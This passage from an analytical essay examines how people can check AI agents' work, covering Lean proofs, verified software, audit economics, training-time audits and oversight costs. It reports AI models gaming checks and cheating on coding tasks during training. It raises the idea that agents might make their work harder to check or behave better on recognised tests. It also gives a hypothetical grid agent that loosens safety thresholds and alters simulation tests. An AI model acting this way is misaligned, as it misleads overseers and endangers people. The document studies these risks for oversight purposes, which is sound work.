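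The better reason to trust Lean is how it checks proofs. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps. Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again.

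Retrying is safe here because so few bad proofs get through. Even if only one attempt in a thousand is sound, 99.9% of the attempts that pass will be sound if the check passes only one unsound attempt in a million. The false-pass rate isn't exactly zero, because Lean has had at least one soundness bug, which can let a checker accept an invalid proof.

AI has also made formal proofs much faster to write. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Checking that proof took a lot of computing power but no mathematical judgement. The Xena post describes one attempt that ran out of memory and a later one that succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

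Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what the principal intended. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it, so anyone trying to prove it would soon find the mistake.

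A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true only because no number qualifies, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't establish the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who knew only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covered that paper's main result.

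Even the right statement can be hard to read. The company Axiom produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The strongest evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

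Reading 5,600 lines is still far easier than proving the classification, so Christiano's comparison holds for difficulty, but it may not hold for cost. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing needed to find all its solutions at about $2,000. That would pay an expert who charged $100 an hour for 20 hours, or two hours per result. When an agent's work is this cheap, having an expert check a proof can cost more than finding it.

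### What a proof about software leaves out

Programs can also come with machine-checked proofs, but producing them used to take a prohibitive amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

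The project started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. Fuzzing can't try every possible input. An input of only eight bytes has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible values, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 580,000 years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data into a library. The proofs guarantee that, for every input under 64 MB, the program will exit without crashing, making a memory-safety error or violating an assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code). *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports about 600,000 lines of proof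 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. While writing the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

A program can be free of crashes and still be useless. A calendar library could give the wrong weekday for every date without ever crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs. They break an implicit rule about how the software should work, and they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

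Before anyone can prove that a program is free of a logic bug, somebody has to write down the rule the program should follow. Such a rule exists for zlib, a widely used compression program, in the published standard for its data format. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux version of zlib conforms to that standard. This is a stronger result than a proof that the program doesn't crash, because it also covers what the program does with the data.

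One commenter on Wentworth's post objected that stating what you want in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code. The 123-library project avoided most of that work by automatically converting existing fuzz tests into specifications, but it could then prove only the properties those tests checked. The objection still applies to richer properties. In *The proof is in the spec*, Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus (2026) report that, as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the project's narrow guarantee supports it.

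Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case where the head of Anthropic's Claude Code asked an AI model to restate a program in Lean and got 16 bug fixes. A developer can confirm each bug in the original program. But a proof that the Lean version has no bugs would apply to the original only as far as the two versions match. Anthropic and Theorem reduced the risk of a mismatch by working on the compiled code itself, though their proofs still rely on a model of the processor and of Linux.

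Alperen Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A principal who hears the phrase should ask which property the proof covers, for which inputs, and on what model of the machine.

### Research that others cannot reconstruct

Most research claims can't come with a proof, so a reviewer depends on what the researcher releases. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process, mostly in AI. Twenty of them (83%) release their code, but only nine (38%) release the seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, and a trace is a record of what the system did. Only 38% of the systems report any method of checking that their results are new.

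A trace matters because the code doesn't show how many attempts came before the published one. Suppose an agent tests 40 ideas that don't work, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. The chance that at least one appears to work is $1-0.95^{40}$, or about 87%. If the agent writes up only that idea, the paper looks like a sound report of a single experiment. A reviewer with the trace can count the 40 attempts in minutes. Without it, the reviewer has to repeat the experiment, which would expose the false result 95% of the time but may take as much work as the original.

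The survey measures disclosure, not error, so systems that withhold traces may still have produced sound results. Its sample is small, and the people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about which files were released. Ding and colleagues advise treating those less certain rates as directional.

Reproducing a result doesn't show that it means what the paper claims. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned how it had identified them. Ding and colleagues contrast such cases with AlphaTensor, which looked for faster ways to multiply matrices and accepted only algebraically correct solutions. Of the nine surveyed systems that ran the whole research loop by themselves, only one tested its results against an external measurement within the loop, and it predates agents built on language models.

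This difference between kinds of work may be growing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely cause is that developers can also use a fast, reliable check as a training reward, so they can improve agents most easily on tasks that are easy to check. A principal who has watched an agent prove hard theorems may trust it too much with an open-ended research question.

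### Delegating alignment research

Alignment research is hard to check because some of its most important results may not be testable until it is too late to correct them. The reasons to delegate it are still strong. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that making superintelligent AI safe could take a huge amount of difficult work, and that people may be too slow to do it in time. Carlsmith's goal is an AI system that does this research at least as well as the best human experts. The first obstacle Carlsmith considers is evaluating the system's work, which could be difficult even if the system isn't working against people.

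Some of the work is easy to check, such as the code for an experiment or a theorem about a simplified model. It is much harder to check whether a training method that works on today's models will also work on far more capable ones.

Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures may not force them to solve it in time. But he expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments, for example by building small models that fail in known ways. These experiments give quick feedback, but the small models are only a proxy, and a method that works on all of them could still fail on a more capable model.

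A commenter on Wentworth's post defended delegation by considering AI systems twice as smart as people that have to help align systems four times as smart. If the first systems are aligned, their help improves the odds. If they aren't, people have already failed, and further research by people alone probably wouldn't have changed much.

The dilemma leaves out an honest system whose mistakes its overseers can't see. Such a system could confidently recommend a flawed method for training its successor. Human researchers make mistakes too, so this isn't a decisive argument against delegation. How AI and human researchers compare depends on whether the AI's mistakes are harder to notice and whether it works slowly enough for people to catch them.

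Formal proof would help less here than it does in mathematics. In the reply about choosing a fridge, a hypothetical AI gave the buyer a proof that one fridge was best for their long-term values. Lean could check every step, but the buyer couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were correct. A proof that an AI system is safe would have the same weakness until someone could define "safe" precisely. Axiom's definitions had to fit a theorem that mathematicians already believed. A definition of safety would lack that check, and a wrong one might well make the proof easier.

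### What makes work easy to check

A precise specification helps most when someone else has already written it, as with the zlib standard. Otherwise, the principal can narrow the request until it is possible to state exactly, but the request then usually covers less of what the principal wants. "Never crashes" is easier to specify than "gives the right weekday", which is easier than "is pleasant to use".

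Fast feedback lets an agent correct mistakes before they become hard to fix. A commenter on Wentworth's post listed ideas that seemed good until people had built and sold them, including supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil. The commenter noted that the problems sometimes took decades to appear. A principal can look for an earlier sign of success, but then needs evidence that the sign predicts the later result.

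It also helps if the parts of a job can be checked separately. The same discussion includes a product made by 100 workers that works only if all of them do their parts correctly. If each worker independently succeeds 99% of the time, the product works only 37% of the time. When it fails, the chance that a particular worker made a mistake rises from 1% to just 1.6%, so the failure gives almost no information about who caused it. Testing each part separately would find the faulty part, but it would not find faults in how the parts fit together, which is where the database in the first section failed.

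Finally, work is easier to check if its errors are easy to notice. A crash is obvious, while a wrong total on an invoice may go unnoticed for months. Programmers can make some hidden errors visible by adding assertions. If the invoice program contains an assertion that the total equals the sum of the lines, a wrong total will stop the program. The kind of proof that Claude wrote for the 123 libraries rules out failed assertions as well as crashes, so it would also rule out a total that doesn't match the lines.

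## How much checking is worth its cost

Even a reliable check takes time or money. A principal that checks everything may spend more than it would have lost to mistakes, so it needs a way to decide which work to check.

### Three choices and their costs

Suppose a firm needs a routine report. It can write the report itself, accept an agent's report unchecked, or check the agent's report. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's report is good, $L$ the loss from accepting a bad one, $d$ the chance that a check catches a bad one, and $c$ the cost of checking.

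If the firm accepts every report, it expects to lose $(1-p)L$ on each. If it checks, it pays $c$ every time and still loses $L$ when a bad report gets past the check, so its expected cost is $c+(1-p)(1-d)L$. Checking is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,d\,L>c.$$

The left side is the loss that the check can be expected to prevent.

For example, suppose a firm loses $1,000 whenever it accepts a bad report. A check costs $60 and catches 80% of bad reports, and rejecting a report costs nothing further. If the firm writes the report itself, it spends $200 and the report is always good.

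| Chance the agent's report is good | Write it | Accept | Check | Cheapest choice | Reports that are bad and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200 | $800 | $220 | Write it | none |
| 90% | $200 | $100 | $80 | Check | 2% |
| 95% | $200 | $50 | $70 | Accept | 5% |
| 98% | $200 | $20 | $64 | Accept | 2% |

When the agent improves from 90% to 95%, the firm's expected cost falls from $80 to $50, but the share of reports that are bad and accepted rises from 2% to 5% because the firm stops checking once the agent passes 92.5%. At that point the share jumps from 1.5% to 7.5%, and it does not fall back to 2% until the agent reaches 98%.

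Replacing rejected work usually costs something too. If the firm has to rewrite each rejected report itself at a cost of $200, catching a bad one saves $800 instead of $1,000. When 90% of reports are good, the check then prevents $64 of losses per report, slightly more than its $60 cost. But if it also wrongly rejects one good report in twenty, needless rewriting adds an average cost of $9 per report. That reduces the benefit to $55, so the check no longer pays for itself. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about regulators who use AI to find violations. When people have to review what the AI flags and have little time, its false alarms matter as much as how much it detects.

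*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer follows this kind of rule. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked drafts of company financial figures. Its instructions counted each line lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. Looking up every line took 27 minutes, so full checking was worthwhile when the stated error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer checked more as the stated rate rose, but not in the pattern the theory predicted.

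### When more bad work matters

If a bad report does only $1,000 of harm, the firm is right to stop checking once the agent gets 95% of reports right. Suppose each bad report also costs the firm's customers $2,000. Replacing a checked 90% agent with an unchecked 95% agent then saves the firm money but raises the total cost to the firm and its customers from $120 to $150 per report. If the firm had to compensate its customers, it would check the 95% agent too, and the total would fall to $90.

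Even a firm that bears all its losses may underestimate $L$ when disasters are rare. Suppose one bad report in a thousand causes a loss of $1 million. The average loss from a bad report is then about $2,000, and checking is again worth its cost when 95% of reports are good. But such a disaster happens on average only once in 20,000 reports, so a firm that has accepted 500 of them has a 97.5% chance of never having seen one.

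Losses can also come all at once. If a firm accepts 100 reports that each have a 5% chance of being bad, it expects to lose $5,000. When the faults are independent, more than ten reports will be bad only about 1% of the time. But if the agent misreads an instruction that applies to every report, they may all be bad. If the reports are either all good or all bad, the firm has a 5% chance of losing $100,000, though its expected loss is still $5,000.

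The first check is very valuable when all 100 reports share a fault. Checking one report costs $60 and has an 80% chance of exposing the fault, which prevents an expected $4,000 of losses. Further checks of the same kind may add little, because a reviewer who misses the fault once will probably miss it again. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-generated research is likely to contain systematic errors that don't resemble human ones, so reviewers may struggle to spot them.

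### Auditing some of the work

In the calculations so far, a check helps only by catching bad work. It can also prevent bad work if the agent responds to the chance of being caught. The principal may then need to check only some of the work.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a firm whose profit only the firm knows unless someone pays for an audit. An investor would like a payment that depends on the profit. But if two unaudited reports led to different payments, the firm would always make the report with the smaller payment. The payment must therefore be fixed whenever there is no audit, and the firm can pay less only if it is audited.

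Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract of this kind calls for an audit only when profits are low. A loan works roughly this way, since the borrower pays a fixed sum and opens its books only if it says it can't pay. Insurance with a deductible is similar, because the insurer investigates only losses large enough to claim.

The principal should concentrate its audits on the reports that a dishonest agent would most like to make. For a borrower, that is a report of a bad year. For an AI agent trained to complete tasks, it is more likely a report that the work is finished and tested. A report of failure needs less checking, unless the agent has a reason to avoid the task.

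Townsend also showed that auditing a random share of the low reports can be better than auditing all of them. Suppose a firm that had a good year can save $40 by reporting a bad one, but saves nothing and pays a $60 penalty if an audit catches the lie. At an audit rate of 40%, the expected saving from lying is 0.6 × $40 = $24, and the expected penalty is 0.4 × $60 = $24. Auditing slightly more than 40% of low reports therefore makes lying unprofitable, at less than half the cost of auditing all of them. Townsend's real examples are tax audits and government audits of banks, whose timing is somewhat random.

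In Townsend's model, the firm knows its own profit and audits are always accurate. But the threat of an audit can't prevent an error that the agent doesn't know it has made. Random checks are still useful, because the principal can use them to estimate how often the work is good. A principal that accepts everything from an agent whose work is good 95% of the time might not notice if an update reduced that to 85%. If it checked a random tenth of 500 reports, it would expect to find about six bad ones after the update, compared with two before, at an average cost of $6 per report.

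### How often to audit during training

In training, a developer can punish gaming by lowering the agent's reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds with probability $s$ and earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent can also game the check, which always earns 1 unless an audit catches it. Getting caught earns −1. If the catch rate is $q$, gaming earns $(1-q)-q=1-2q$ on average, so it pays better than honest work when

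$$q<\frac{1-s}{2}.$$

To remove the advantage of gaming, the developer has to catch at least 10% of gamed attempts on an easy task with $s=0.8$, and at least 40% on a hard one with $s=0.2$. If audits recognise gaming only 80% of the time, it has to audit at least 12.5% of attempts on the easy task and 50% on the hard one.

The necessary catch rates also depend on the size of the penalty. If a caught attempt earned 0, like an ordinary failure, they would be 20% and 80%. With a penalty of 9, they would be 2% and 8%. This suggests that a developer could save money by auditing rarely and setting severe penalties.

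In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on small language models trained to score highly with a learned judge. An audit replaced the judge's score with one from a better judge and penalized the model if the original score was too high. The expected penalty was the same in each case, but the chance of an audit ranged from 2% to 20%. Independent AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% with rare, severe audits and 71.4% with frequent, mild ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, since a few heavily penalized answers dominated each training update. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

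Audits can also fail because they are spread too thinly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, used a penalty equivalent to the −1 above. Their model initially cheated on about a quarter of its attempts at programming problems, and they audited up to a third of the attempts that passed the ordinary check. When they chose these attempts at random, the model was cheating 46–56% of the time by the end of training. This is unsurprising on hard problems, because catching a third of the cheating removes its advantage only when honest work succeeds at least a third of the time.

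Li and colleagues did much better by first auditing the problems with the fewest passing attempts. Cheating fell to near zero within about ten training steps, and the audits cost about half as much. Under GRPO, their training method, a pass earns more when the other attempts at the same problem fail. In a group of sixteen attempts, a lone pass gets about four times the reinforcement that each pass gets when eight succeed. Problems with few passes are also likely to be hard, and the formula calls for the most audits on hard problems. When an attempt caught cheating earned the same as an ordinary failure, this targeting worked no better than auditing random groups.

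If an agent can learn the rule for targeting audits, it may be able to avoid them. Wang and colleagues also tried auditing answers on which two judges disagreed by more than a set amount. This gave the highest preference rate of any partial audit, 73.1%, but slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, though the excess was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The auditor also needs an incentive to check the work. If audits deter all gaming, an auditor rewarded only for catching it will receive no reward and may stop checking carefully. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) addresses this by jointly setting the rewards for the AI that solves a task and the AI that audits it. These rewards take into account both whether the answer was right and whether the auditor inspected the work.

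### When the checker bears only part of the loss

In most organisations, an employee decides whether to check and does the checking, but doesn't bear all the consequences of a mistake. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task personally, hand it to an AI system unchecked, or hand it over and spend some effort checking. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task. The worker chooses the option that is best for them, taking the effort into account, and Huang and colleagues then ask whether the institution is better off.

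In the main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort. A worker who can't check the AI's work at all, and for whom doing the task takes effort worth 2, gains 0.6 by delegating, because they save that effort and lose 1.4 from the ten-point drop in the chance of success. The institution loses 2.6 from the extra failures and saves only 0.6 in effort, so it is worse off by 2.

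A worker who can't check will do every task personally if the effort costs 1.3 and delegate every task if it costs 1.5. The switch is sudden because the gain or loss from delegating is the same for each task, so mixing the two never helps. Huang and colleagues show that the switch becomes gradual if delegating a larger share of the work brings increasing costs of its own.

Getting better at checking can make the work worse. With an effort cost of 1.2, a worker who checks poorly does all the work personally and succeeds 75% of the time. If the worker gets slightly better at checking, it can become worthwhile to delegate everything and catch about a quarter of the AI's errors, which lowers the success rate to 71.5%.

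A better AI system can have the same effect. Suppose its success rate rises from 65% to 70%. A worker who can't check and whose effort costs 1 used to do the task personally, with a 75% success rate, but will now delegate it, so the success rate falls to 70%. This resembles the firm that stopped checking at 95%, except that here the worker makes the decision and the institution loses from it.

In this model, workers who delegate but check poorly get worse, including some who were efficient at doing the work themselves. Those who check well improve, even if they are slow at the work. Workers can get worse without being lazy or misjudging the AI, though overestimating it makes the losses more common. Paying workers for visible checking reduces the losses. Giving them a larger stake in success helps in some cases and does harm in others.

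### When competence outweighs different values

An agent may also choose badly for the principal because its goals differ from the principal's. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when such an agent is still worth using. They compare agents on accuracy, values and *reach*, meaning the options and problems available to the agent. In their model, the principal either makes the decision or delegates it without checking the agent's choice.

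In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so Alice always opens it. Bob learns one of the two values that aren't in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him decide would be worth 2.33 to her. But Bob values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. As a result, he sometimes opens boxes he should leave closed or leaves closed boxes he should open, which reduces the value of delegating to 1.92.

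Bob's better information therefore gains Alice 0.33, but his different values lose her 0.42, so she should decide herself. (Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their total omits two of the cases in which Bob chooses well, which makes the difference look larger.) Different values do harm only when they change a decision, so if Bob's valuation differed from Alice's by less than 1 in either direction, he would make the same choices as a perfectly aligned agent, and Alice should delegate.

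An agent's reach, meaning the options it has access to, can matter more than its beliefs or values. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Bob has access to two good boxes that Alice doesn't. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice earns 0.67 on average and Bob earns 1.90, so Alice would gain from hiring Bob even if he kept 1 for himself each time. But greater reach can also expose the principal to worse options. For example, an agent with access to the company's bank account could make a payment that can't be reversed.

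Herrmann and colleagues also prove that a principal can sensibly delegate *every* decision only if, on learning what the agent believes and values, it would agree with the agent's preferences over all the available options. To delegate a particular kind of work, it is enough that the expected gains exceed the expected losses, but these are hard to estimate. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning from repeated trials, but acknowledge that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

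### What checking costs in practice

Few studies measure both how long people spend checking AI work and how many errors they catch. Huang and colleagues do so using records of clinicians reading chest X-rays. One clinician averaged 172.5 units of time per case alone and 116.8 with the AI's answers, about a third less (the researchers don't state the unit). By fitting their model to these figures, they estimate that the clinician spent nearly all of the assisted time checking but caught only about 9% of the AI's errors.

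The estimate is very uncertain. Of 38 cases, the clinician got 17 fully correct working alone and 15 with the AI's help. The AI got 14 correct, so the 9% depends on one extra correct case. It also assumes that the clinician always started from the AI's answer. The time saving is better supported than the catch rate.

Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which two systems' unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, presumably because the second system's mistakes were easier to identify in advance. At $60 a review, the first system would cost $5,760 more to check over 1,000 jobs. The same paper cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

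People can also check carefully and still miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any obvious sign. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden faults. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of it but misread it. In an earlier study of 12 people, participants accepted plausible work without evaluating it thoroughly and realised this only afterwards.

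Better displays may save time without helping people catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of showing what a computer-using agent had done. With the usual list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. In the earlier formula, it reduced the time spent checking and left the catch rate about the same. The time saved is useful, but the extra confidence could lead a principal to overestimate the protection it gets.

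A check may not be worth doing if the reviewer catches fewer bad reports. If the firm's reviewer lost concentration and caught 40% of bad reports instead of 80%, each $60 check of an agent that is right 90% of the time would prevent only $40 of losses on average. Such lapses are plausible when an agent is usually right, because the reviewer seldom finds anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that people check more when checking takes less effort or when the consequences of an error are more obvious to them. It describes a reviewer who skims as weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. But nearly all its evidence predates agents that work on long tasks, so the size of the effect on those tasks is uncertain.

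### Why software can be cheaper to monitor

Some kinds of monitoring cost much less with an AI agent than with an employee. A principal can keep a complete log of the agent's actions and search it later for problems that nobody anticipated. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with reinforcement learning, recommends logging every attempt in full so that developers can ask new questions about old runs without paying to repeat them.

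*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people can't review an agent's actions as fast as the agent produces them. A log is therefore most useful when the principal can search it for something specific, such as any change to a test file.

The firm can also run each job twice and review only those where the two answers differ. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time and a second run costs almost nothing. If mistakes are independent and two wrong answers never match, the firm reviews 19% of jobs and still catches 80% of the bad ones. Its expected cost falls from $80 to about $31 per job.

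However, copies of an agent tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the bad answers are the same in both runs, the firm never reviews those. It then pays about $66 per job, still less than $80, but accepts bad work 6% of the time instead of 2%. Comparing runs also works best when the job has a single short answer, since two correct programs can differ on almost every line.

Finally, a principal can plant test cases. Giving an agent jobs with known answers shows how often its work is good, and adding known faults to finished work shows how often a checker notices them. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested several AI reviewers on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best reviewer found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Every reviewer missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information. Litvak didn't measure false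 alarms, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

The same method works on human reviewers. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted faults, the firm can estimate the catch rate at about 80%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Planting faults regularly may also keep the reviewer alert when the agent seldom makes mistakes. Planted jobs are less reliable for measuring an agent that can recognise a test, because it may behave better on them than on real jobs.

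## Whether more capable agents widen the gap

When a principal measures how often an agent's work is good, the result applies to that agent on that kind of job. The next agent will be more capable, and the principal will probably give it harder work. Three questions then matter, which studies often mix: how often agents hack on jobs of a fixed difficulty, how often they hack on the jobs people actually give them, and how often anyone notices the hacking.

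The answers can differ. Suppose an old agent hacks on 4% of easy jobs and 20% of hard ones, and 90% of its jobs are easy. Overall, it hacks on 5.6% of its jobs. A new agent hacks on only 2% of easy jobs and 15% of hard ones, but it can do more hard jobs, so they make up half of its work. Overall, it hacks on 8.5% of its jobs. If the principal misses a quarter of the old agent's hacks and half of the new agent's subtler ones, the share of jobs with an undetected hack roughly triples, from 1.4% to about 4.3%.

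### The premises on each side

More capable agents may widen the gap for three reasons. They can find more ways to get a high score, including ones that the designer of the check never considered. Principals also give them longer jobs, with results that are harder to check. And their work may become too advanced for the principal to understand. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano expects the most likely dangers to come in a world with "very few humans who understand the most important domains".

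Even if all of this is true, the gap widens only if checks improve more slowly than agents do and the score still drives the agents' behaviour.

On the other hand, a more capable agent is better at working out what the principal meant, including what nobody wrote down. Its honest work also succeeds more often, so it has less to gain from gaming the check, as the earlier calculation of audit rates showed. But the incentive returns if the principal gives it harder jobs, where it succeeds only as often as before. The disagreement is therefore partly about which jobs principals will give more capable agents.

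### More tools, more to check

Besides their proposition about divided effort, Wang and Huang proved one about agents that use many tools, such as a web browser, a database and an email account. Each tool adds at least one quality that matters, namely whether the agent used it correctly. Some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent copied the right figures from the database into the email. If a share $\alpha$ of all pairs interact like this, the number of qualities for an agent with $T$ tools is

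$$N(T)\geq T+\alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

Proposition 2 assumes that checking each quality takes at least some fixed amount of resources. If the resources the principal puts into checks grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, coverage falls towards zero as the agent gets more tools. Wang and Huang think these resources normally grow this slowly. Connecting each new tool takes about the same amount of work, but checking how it works with every existing tool takes more work each time.

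Suppose half of all pairs interact and the principal can afford two checks per tool. Coverage is then at most $8/(T+3)$.

| Tools | Qualities that matter (at least) | Checks | Coverage (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 32.5 | 20 | 62% |
| 20 | 115 | 40 | 35% |
| 100 | 2,575 | 200 | 8% |

To keep coverage at 62% with 100 tools, the principal would need about 1,585 checks, or 16 per tool.

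The result depends on $\alpha$ staying the same as the number of tools grows. Wang and Huang defend this by ruling out tools that never interact, because combining such tools would be pointless. But in a middle case, each tool interacts with only a few others, and programmers often try to design large systems this way. If each tool has four partners, there are two interacting pairs and three qualities per tool. Two checks per tool then cover 67% of the qualities, however many tools there are.

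Counting qualities also treats them as equally important. Take the earlier example in which each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and suppose the agent cares only about its score. If all 2,575 qualities are equally valuable, checking 200 of them preserves 28% of the work's best possible value. If those 200 are each worth ten times as much as any of the others, checking them preserves about 95%. Wang and Huang also claim that the distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage. But Proposition 1, which they rely on, proves only that some distortion exists, not that it always grows as coverage falls.

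A principal could avoid the counting by checking the end result. If an agent uses ten tools to prepare a sales report, comparing the report with the true sales figures tests every tool and pair of tools that affected those figures. As with Proposition 1, a single score can control this many qualities if it gives each one its proper weight, although Wang and Huang object that it can't. In practice, though, some qualities don't show in the result. The sales figures can be correct even if the agent emailed the customer list to the wrong person along the way. Checking the end result therefore helps a lot with faults in the product but very little with side effects.

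Proposition 2 is about tools and doesn't directly concern an agent's ability. Wang and Huang suggest testing it by varying the number of tools given to the same model and measuring the qualities that no check covers.

### A conjecture about degrading the check

Proposition 2 treats the check as fixed, but Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would put effort into making its work harder to check. It could do this without touching the test files, by producing work so complex that the evaluator could no longer assess it accurately. They call gaming a fixed check the *Goodhart regime* and degrading the check the *Campbell regime*, after the social scientist Donald Campbell.

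They expect this change because real work has diminishing returns. In a made-up example, an agent that puts $e$ units of effort into real work scores $\sqrt e$, and each unit spent making the work look good adds 0.1. The first units of real work add much more than 0.1, but after 25 units, another adds slightly less. An agent with a budget of 25 or less therefore does only real work, while a more capable agent spends everything beyond 25 on appearances. If each unit spent on appearances also lowers the work's value to the principal by 0.05, because the work becomes harder to maintain, raising the budget from 25 to 45 lowers that value from 5 to 4. Wang and Huang call this a *capability trap*, a range in which greater capability makes the outcome worse for the principal.

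Wang and Huang conjecture this and give only a partial argument for it. They haven't proved that the net benefit of degrading the check always behaves as their argument requires. In the example, the result depends on appearances always yielding 0.1 per unit. If appearances also had diminishing returns, the agent would divide its extra effort between the two. If the check were a proof checker, which complexity can't confuse, appearances would add nothing.

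The conjecture also assumes that the check never covers more as the agent becomes more capable. More capable agents tend to produce longer and more complicated work, but they may also explain it better. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read. This looks like the Campbell regime, but it came from training on a flawed reward, so it isn't evidence that greater capability alone has this effect.

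### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer must tell a very capable agent before the agent can safely maximise a fixed objective. The objectives they study depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

They give the example of a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also changes the simulator to keep passing the tests. The grid now has fewer outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent could not create this risk because it could hardly get a code change accepted.

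Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an average result below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between the results of two baseline agents. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, so it is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary objective, so it could rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

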